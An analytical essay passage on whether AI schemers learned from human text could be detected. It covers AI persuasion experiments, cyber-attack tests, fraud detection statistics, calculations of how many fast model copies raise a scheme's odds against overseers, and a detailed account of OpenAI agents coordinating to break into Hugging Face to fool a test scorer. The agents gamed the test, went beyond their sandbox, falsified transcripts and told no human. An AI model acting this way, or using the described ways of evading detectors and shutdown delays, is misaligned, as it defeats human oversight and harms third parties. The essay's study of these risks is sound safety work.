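A schemer needs to persuade people, and there is now good evidence on how well current models do this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an unidentified partner, then rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

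The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
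|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They became slightly more persuasive, but the change could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

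The models wrote an average of 294 words per message and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and speed, the models lost their large lead and were roughly as persuasive as the elite, coached debaters. The limited models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the limits.

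The result also held for small amounts of money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. However, a schemer may need to persuade someone only once, for example to approve a payment.

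The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. This is worrying for anyone who relies on people to catch a liar in conversation. But the participants were strangers to their partners and had no particular reason to investigate them, whereas an auditor who suspects fraud can check records outside the conversation.

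Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a model can out-persuade expert humans in writing, but they tested finished assistants, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning taught the skill. Pretraining could have supplied the facts and arguments, with post-training making the models better at delivering them. The researchers also told the models to use an information-heavy strategy that earlier research had found effective.

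### A simulated network attack

Breaking into computer systems is another skill that could help a schemer, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on it. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

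A single model could sometimes carry out a long task that requires a specialist, but human experts could complete the same attack, so the scores don't show skill beyond the human range. Like the persuasion experiments, the test covers finished models, so it can't show how much of their skill came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning. The newer version scored higher, but AISI doesn't say what changed between the two, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

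AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model begins with access to them. The test measures whether a model can finish an attack, but a real schemer would also have to hide the attack from the people who run the network. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

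## How often are human schemers caught?

Human schemers have to get past colleagues, auditors and police, unlike the models in AISI's undefended network. If the competence claim is true, the danger from a villain learned from human text depends on how often people catch schemers as skilled as they are.

The word "caught" covers very different outcomes. An embezzler is caught if a manager stops his first false payment, but also if the police arrest him ten years later, after he has spent all the money. To support the detectability claim, the evidence must show that people expose schemes, that they do so quickly, and that the schemers have done little harm by then.

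### Judging liars by their behaviour

One way to catch a schemer is to notice that he is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged statements by 16 strangers, one statement per stranger, usually less than a minute long. About half the statements were lies, so guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. The average score was 54 per cent. Averages for the 292 groups with such scores ranged from 31 to 73 per cent, but much of that spread was due to chance because many groups were small.

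The judges recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. They would have spotted slightly more lies by tossing a coin, because they tended to believe what they heard. Their overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the statements are lies. If that share is *L*, and the judges behave the same way whatever the mix,

accuracy = 0.47 × *L* + 0.61 × (1 − *L*)

With *L* at one half, this gives an accuracy of 54 per cent. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the data in light of truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest. It also considers the effects of using equal numbers of lies and truths. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, the formula would give an accuracy of about 61 per cent, but the judges would still miss more than half the lies.

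Their suspicions are also poor evidence of lying. The judges called 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths deceptive. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, only about 1.2 per cent of the statements they call deceptive would be lies.

Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that experienced judges were no better at spotting lies than inexperienced ones. The highest individual scores, around 75 per cent, were no better than the luckiest guesser would have achieved.

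These experiments don't measure how likely a fraudster is to be caught. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speaker, had special training or used aids such as a polygraph. Only about 12 per cent of the groups had any special incentive to succeed. An employer can spend weeks investigating and compare an employee's story with bank records. But the results show that a stranger's behaviour in a short conversation reveals little about whether they are lying, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people hardly noticed when a persuader made false claims.

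### Frauds that come to light

In practice, investigators rely more on documents and on what other people tell them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases in which people stole from or cheated their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

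The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000. The average loss was much higher, at $1,457,000, because a few cases were very large. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5 per cent that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. All these fraudsters were eventually exposed, but 56 per cent of the victims recovered nothing and only 15 per cent recovered everything.

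Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers, suppliers or anonymous sources. So tips from the victims' own employees exposed about a quarter of all the frauds. Investigators also noticed at least one warning sign in the behaviour of 84 per cent of the fraudsters, most often living beyond their means. Such signs are easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, and ACFE doesn't report how many honest employees show them.

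The fraudster's position made a large difference, as the table shows.

| Who committed the fraud | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $475,000 |
| One person acting alone | 12 months | $55,000 |
| Two people | 12 months | $125,000 |
| Three or more people | 12 months | $324,000 |

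Whether or not executives are better liars than clerks, they control more money and can often overrule the people who are supposed to check on them. A schemer of ordinary skill can therefore do far more damage, over a longer time, from a powerful position.

These figures all describe detected frauds. A fraud that nobody detects has no recorded end, so it can't lengthen the median. If most frauds go undetected, the typical fraud is never caught, rather than caught after a year.

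### Estimating what nobody saw

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud people normally miss, using the sudden scrutiny of companies audited by Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that later collapsed. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, journalists, investors and new auditors all began to look hard at Andersen's other clients.

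They compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies couldn't have foreseen Andersen's collapse, so it can't have affected their decision to cheat. For each group,

share of companies exposed = share cheating × chance that a cheat is exposed

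The calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that cheating was equally common in both groups, and the second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every cheat among Andersen's former clients. Dividing one group's equation by the other's then removes the unknown share of companies that cheated:

normal chance of exposure = share of other companies exposed / share of former clients exposed

For example, one measure counts companies that had to correct their published accounts for reasons other than clerical error. The reported totals imply that 51 of the 353 former clients (14.4 per cent) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 per cent) made such corrections. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so normal scrutiny would expose about a third of such cases.

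If the second assumption is wrong and the extra scrutiny misses some fraud, even more goes undetected than the calculation suggests. Suppose that 15 per cent of companies in both groups cheat and normal scrutiny exposes a third of them, or 5 per cent of companies. If the extra scrutiny exposes only 12 per cent, the calculation gives a detection rate of 5/12, or 42 per cent, instead of a third. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on the share of fraud that people normally detect.

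The first assumption is more open to doubt, because Andersen's clients might have committed more fraud than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud, or of the risk of fraud, for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This suggests that the scrutiny exposed misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed misconduct sooner, there should have been less left to find at the former clients in the later period.

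The estimated chance of exposure ranges from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on what counts as misconduct. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45). They base it on corrected accounts and on frauds that auditors helped to reveal, because the new auditors were most likely to find these. Auditors helped to reveal only 21 frauds, so most of the evidence comes from corrected accounts, which don't always involve deliberate deceit. The frauds are also alleged rather than proven, since companies usually settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to mislead. An early draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) put the share detected lower, at a quarter.

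In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of the large companies in the comparison group were committing an alleged securities fraud (misleading investors) that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives the researchers' estimate that about 10 per cent were committing such fraud, detected or not. Using the ratio for securities fraud itself, 0.47, would give about 7 per cent. By either estimate, at least half of these frauds stayed hidden.

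### Two long careers

A schemer can go uncaught for years even when people are looking for him. Robert Hanssen, an agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), began selling secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. In 1985 he named three Soviet intelligence officers who were secretly working for the United States. Another American spy, Aldrich Ames, had also betrayed them, and the Soviet Union executed two of the three. The FBI was looking for a spy but spent years investigating an innocent officer of the Central Intelligence Agency. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file on him that included a recording of his voice.

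Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, told clients that he was investing their money, but he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. He said this began in the early 1990s, though prosecutors believed it had begun earlier. Starting in 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent detailed warnings to the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigated Madoff more than once but never established whether his trades had taken place. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, clients asked to withdraw more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. His clients' latest statements showed about $65 billion, almost none of which existed.

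Both men were caught and died in prison, but they were exposed too late for the people they had harmed. Hanssen's secret depended on people in Russian intelligence, and one of them eventually sold it. Madoff's scheme needed new deposits and failed when withdrawals exceeded them. A scheme without either weakness might have lasted longer, since neither man was caught by an interviewer who saw through his lies. Two famous cases can't show how common such long deceptions are, but they show that human skill is sometimes enough to deceive professional investigators for well over a decade.

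### Learning from the ones who failed

Hanssen and Madoff are famous because they were exposed. We have no comparable accounts of spies who retired undetected, so our picture of schemers comes mostly from those who failed. Suppose there are 100 careless schemers and 100 careful ones, and people catch 80 of the careless and 20 of the careful. Of the 100 schemers caught, 80 are careless. Someone who studied only those cases would think most schemers are careless, although only half are, and might conclude that schemers always slip up eventually.

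Many exposed frauds never become public, which narrows the written record further. Employers referred only 54 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's survey to the police or prosecutors. Of those who did not refer a case, 35 per cent said they feared bad publicity. News stories and court reports are therefore mostly about schemers who were caught and whose victims let the case become public.

This could make a villain that a model learns from the record easy to catch. If most fraudsters in the training text confide in a colleague or start spending lavishly, the model's fraudster may do the same. It would then be copying methods that had already failed for other people, and might be less competent than the average human fraudster.

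But the same documents also explain what went wrong. ACFE's survey reports how investigators learned of each fraud and which habits aroused suspicion, and a court judgment may describe the mistake that gave a defendant away. A character that used this information could avoid those mistakes. This is the more likely outcome if developers accidentally select a villain while training a capable assistant, because a good assistant can already explain how people usually detect fraud.

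Even a careful reader can't learn from failures alone how safe a method is. By Bayes' rule,

P(caught | method) = P(method | caught) × P(caught) / P(method)

The record gives some idea of P(method | caught), the share of exposed fraudsters who used a method. For example, 21 per cent of ACFE's cases involved false or inflated bills. But it doesn't give P(method), the share of all fraudsters who use the method, because that includes those nobody has found. If 10 per cent of all fraudsters use false bills, those who do are about twice as likely to be caught as fraudsters in general. If 40 per cent use them, those who do are only about half as likely. A villain that knew every mistake in the record could therefore still misjudge its chances of being caught, which might make it reckless or needlessly timid.

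Successful deceptions leave text behind, but it isn't labeled as deceptive. If nobody questions a forged invoice, it stays in the company's files as an ordinary invoice. A model trained on such files learns what a convincing invoice looks like, but it can't learn which invoices were forged or what else the forger did to avoid detection.

### How societies survive their schemers

People have never caught all the schemers among them, and most institutions have survived anyway, partly because each schemer usually has limited reach. A dishonest clerk can empty the accounts he controls but not those of every company in the country. Dyck and colleagues estimate that corporate fraud destroys about 1.6 per cent of the value of listed American companies each year, which was about $830 billion in 2021. An economy can bear a loss of that size. In this respect, the human record supports Garriga-Alonso's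 view that we can fail many times and still be all right.

Schemers are also at risk because the people around them have their own reasons to talk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Much of the exposure came from employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than from investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward. Rivals also have reasons to investigate. Markopolos first examined Madoff's results because his employer wanted a product that could compete with them.

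Accomplices are less certain to expose a scheme. They know the most about it, and one may talk after a quarrel or to get a lighter sentence. But several of Madoff's employees helped falsify records for years, and none exposed him. If accomplices reliably talked, larger groups should be exposed sooner, but in ACFE's survey, groups of three or more lasted as long as people acting alone and took almost six times as much money. Perhaps a group's greater ability to get around checks cancels out the extra risk that somebody talks. The survey can't settle this because it doesn't include groups that nobody exposed.

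The human record therefore supports the claim that a villain is a manageable failure better than the claim that villains can be caught. Societies miss many schemers but cope because most of them can do only limited harm before somebody talks or the money runs out. How far this applies to a villain in a language model depends on how much the model controls and whether anyone around it has a reason to inform on it. Copies of the same model may have no such reason.

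## What do speed and many copies add to human-level skill?

The embezzlers and spies in the last section worked at human speed, alone or in small groups. A language model can write faster than anyone can read, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Even Dearnaley, who argues for a cap on skill, agreed that minds of human ability could transform the world if they were cheap and fast. To see how speed and numbers affect what a schemer can do, suppose that each copy is only as good as a competent person at each step, and vary only the copies' speed, their number and how well they coordinate.

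### Working faster and in parallel

An adult reads English at roughly 240 words a minute. The elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wrote about 34 words a minute, including thinking time. Commercial language models vary widely in speed, but 80 tokens a second is ordinary. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 3,600 words a minute, or 15 times as fast as a person reads and about 100 times as fast as the debaters wrote. If 1,000 copies wrote at this speed, 15,000 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

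Many copies can achieve a lot even if each one is slow. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described how about 50 AI workflows running in parallel had ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. (Porting means rewriting a program to do the same job in another language or on another system.) If the workflows shared the work equally, each produced about 40 lines an hour, day and night. A programmer working at that pace for eight hours each weekday would need more than six years to port all of it.

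Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had roughly 30,000 agents running at once. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Even at human speed, 30,000 agents would do as much in an hour as one person does in about 15 years of full-time work.

Extra copies help less when some steps have to wait for others. If a share *f* of a job can be divided among *n* copies and the rest must happen in order, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

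1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90% of a task can be split among copies (*f* = 0.9), even 1,000 copies finish only about ten times as fast as one. Porting software suits parallel work because copies can rewrite many files at the same time and a computer can test the results. But a fraud often depends on events that the schemer can't hurry. A thousand copies could prepare convincing invoices within minutes and still have to wait until the end of the month for the company to pay.

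### Three hundred attempts

Suppose each attempt to get a false invoice paid has probability *p* of succeeding and probability *q* of being noticed, and all these events are independent. In *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, and the chance of being noticed at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If *p* and *q* are both 1 per cent, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of each. Quoting only one of these figures would be misleading, because the outcome depends on which event comes first.

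In 98.01 per cent of attempts, the invoice is not paid and nobody notices. In 0.99 per cent it is paid unnoticed, in another 0.99 per cent it is noticed and not paid, and in the remaining 0.01 per cent it is both paid and noticed. If the scheme ends as soon as anyone notices, the first attempt that is paid or noticed decides the outcome, and it is equally likely to be a success or an exposure. In general, if *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that it is noticed, the chance that success comes first is roughly *p*/(*p* + *q*), whatever the number of copies.

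This is still far better for the schemer than a single attempt, which has a 1 per cent chance of success. But a person who made 300 attempts over several years would have the same even odds. With extra copies, the decisive attempt comes sooner but is no more likely to succeed. To do better, the schemer must change *p* or *q*, as the table shows.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Chance that success comes first |
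|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Failures almost never leave a trace | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| The copies have practised in private | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| Overseers are ten times as alert | 1% | 10% | 9% |

Practising in private could be the most useful of these changes for a large group. If the copies had the program a company uses to spot false invoices, they could test thousands of invoices on it and submit only one that passed, so the company would never see the failures. A human forger with the same program would have time for far fewer tests.

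### An hour's delay

So far the scheme has ended the moment anyone noticed it, but overseers usually need time to respond. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one attempt an hour, finishing at different times, and it takes an hour to shut them all down after the first one is noticed. About 1,000 more attempts will finish during that hour. The scheme fails only if somebody notices before any attempt has succeeded and all the later attempts fail too. If *m* attempts fit into the delay, the chance of this is about

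*q*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*

With *p* and *q* at 1 per cent, a person who makes one attempt an hour has time for one more before the shutdown, which raises the chance of success only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. With 1,000 copies, the chance of failure is about 1 in 46,000, and on average ten attempts succeed before the shutdown. If each copy worked ten times as fast, the same 1,000 attempts would take only six minutes.

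An automatic system that stopped every copy within a second would leave time for only 0.3 further attempts on average, which would bring the odds back to about even. The delay also matters less if overseers can undo the damage, which may be possible the next morning for a bank payment but is impossible for a published secret.

### Repeated mistakes and shared secrets

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same knowledge and the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their plan has a fatal mistake that none of them can see, and a 10 per cent chance that the plan is sound and each attempt succeeds one time in ten. The average chance of success is still 1 per cent per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds falls from 95 per cent to about 10 per cent. If each attempt still has an independent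 1 per cent chance of being noticed, the copies are as likely as before to be caught.

Copies of a model can try different approaches, because programs usually add some randomness when choosing the model's words. They can also share the results of earlier attempts, which helps them avoid repeating a mistake once they have recognised it. Sharing results doesn't help with a false belief that all the copies hold.

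Shared goals could help copies keep a plot secret better than humans can. Tips exposed many of the human frauds in the last section, and each person who joins a plot might inform on it. If 20 people join and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing, the plot stays secret with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If copies have the same 5 per cent chance of informing but would all make the same choice, the plot stays secret with probability 95 per cent, whether there are 20 copies or 1,000.

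Real copies fall somewhere between these cases. Each one receives different instructions and messages, so one might refuse a request that another accepts. Their goals can also conflict. If each copy's goal is to pass its own test, their goals are of the same kind but may require different outcomes, just as two people who both want a promotion may become rivals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report both came out on 26 August 2026.

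OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them work for days. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and at least some of those 198 were impossible. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

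OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

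Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving their tasks. But they believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as speaking of helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test.

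The incident shows the effect of scale and isn't evidence of a villain persona. The agents had no apparent wish to harm Hugging Face, and when they tried to deceive, they usually targeted a program rather than a person. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. This doesn't make the agents innocent, because many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

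Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the result and shared it, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the group had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. The agents also downloaded four private collections of code.

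Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
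| 5 July | OpenAI investigated an outage and found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Staff took the system offline and made changes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged further activity on its internal systems | Staff investigated and began to stop the test |
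| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face and started containing the agents |

OpenAI therefore learned that it was responsible nine days after the agents first read files on Hugging Face's servers, and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that this had already been done (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other in early July.

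In the earlier calculation, *q* was the chance that somebody notices an attempt, and the first detection ended the scheme. But neither of the two alerts before the attack led to a lasting shutdown. If only one detection in three does, the effective value of *q* falls from 1 to 0.33 per cent, and the chance that success comes first rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

### What the numbers added

The attack doesn't fully isolate the effect of scale, because the agents were also highly skilled and found previously unknown security flaws. The best available comparison is Wijk and colleagues' judgment that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They add that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

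One agent could not have run some experiments alone. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never learn from how the scorer treated that answer. In a group, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others after it had stopped. Other agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. One with a lot of working time left hesitated, then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A human plotter may go to prison for a failed attempt, so few would volunteer to fail for the group.

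The agents also divided up the work. About ten hours after the message board started, a new agent took over the first agent's notes and began assigning jobs. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. It complained that "too many duplicate efforts" were under way, and the agents introduced rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. These rules worked unevenly. One agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent.

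More than a thousand agents also failed to correct a shared mistake. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the test would check how an agent had obtained its code, so they spent days and a great deal of work trying to defeat that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and any of them could have passed by submitting the code they had already worked out.

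None of the agents told a human what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. If each agent had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that none would report was about 1 in 470,000. So either the agents were much less likely than that to report, or they tended to make the same choice for the same reasons. Some said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. An easy way to contact staff might have changed the result, so their silence doesn't prove they were loyal to each other.

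The agents also didn't always agree. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Their willingness to cooperate may also have come partly from training. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to look for unofficial ways to do the same. The two different models worked together on the board, so agents don't have to be identical to cooperate.

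### Records and automatic checks

Coordination on this scale leaves a great deal of evidence, including a more complete record of who suggested what than human conspiracies usually leave. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents whose transcripts they had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour.

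The agents produced 70,000 messages and files in five days, too many for people to read in time. At ten seconds each, one person would need about five working weeks to get through them. The investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and found that the copies often made mistakes. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

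Overseers can also use fast, automatic systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that leading models' safety rules at first blocked some of this work because it involved analysing malicious software. Hugging Face then switched to GLM, a family of models that anyone can download.

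OpenAI says the monitoring system it has introduced since the attack, which examines agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Together these steps could take an hour, which in the earlier example gave 1,000 copies time for about 1,000 more attempts. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

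## Are villains in language models easier to catch than people?

People miss many human schemers, but the developers of a language model might catch an equally skilled villain in it because they can observe and test it more closely. They can store everything the model writes, including the reasoning before its answers, and run it through the same situation hundreds of times. They can also record the numbers the model computes as it works. An employer who suspects a clerk of fraud can check his invoices and question his colleagues, but he can't put the clerk back in the same situation to see whether he would steal again, or look inside his head.

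### Reading and rerunning

Some villains have already revealed themselves in their written reasoning. The paperclip character wrote down its secret, although researchers had prompted it to have one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) saw something similar without prompting the model to play a villain. They used reinforcement learning to reward versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or cars. Before this training, the model's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for correct advice did this much less often.

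Overseers can find rare behaviour by rerunning a situation many times. Suppose a model would forge an invoice 1 per cent of the time when it had the chance. One test would probably miss this, but 300 tests have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one forgery, and the overseer loses little when a test finds nothing. A human suspect would remember the first test and be on his guard in the next, whereas each run of a model normally starts with no memory of the others.

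A model that passes 300 test runs may still be dishonest. If it forged one invoice in 10,000, it would pass all 300 about 97 per cent of the time, and then forge about 100 invoices in a million real cases. Test runs also cover only the situations that the overseer thought to test.

### Why a human-like villain should be easier to find

An audit of a model is a systematic search for hidden goals and harmful behaviour. Some researchers worry that when an advanced AI deceives, its internal activity might look nothing like human deception, so auditors wouldn't know what to search for. Marks and colleagues think the persona selection model gives three reasons for optimism.

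A villain learned from human text should have familiar motives. If dangerous behaviour grows out of ambition or resentment, auditors can start with a list of human failings rather than imagine alien ones. The model should also reuse what it learned in pretraining, so its internal activity when the Assistant deceives someone should resemble its activity when it reads about a deceitful person. Auditors can therefore use the many human examples to learn what deception looks like inside the model. The model also has to keep portraying the character as it writes, so the character's traits may show up in its internal activity. A probe, a small program that estimates from this activity whether a trait is present, might then detect a villain even when its words look innocent. Anthropic builds probes for traits such as deception when it audits models before release.

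There is good evidence that models reuse much of what they learned. Tools built to read a base model's internal activity usually also work after post-training. According to Marks and colleagues, one 2025 comparison found that less than 1 per cent of the features it studied (patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas) were specific to the post-trained model. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed a model away from the Assistant along this direction, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant.

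Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may look stronger than it is, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would find mostly reused features because those are the ones they can interpret.

### Villains that nobody meant to train

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied way of producing a villain by mistake. It occurs when training on one narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security weakness the answer didn't mention. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new tasks.

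The researchers then asked the trained model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

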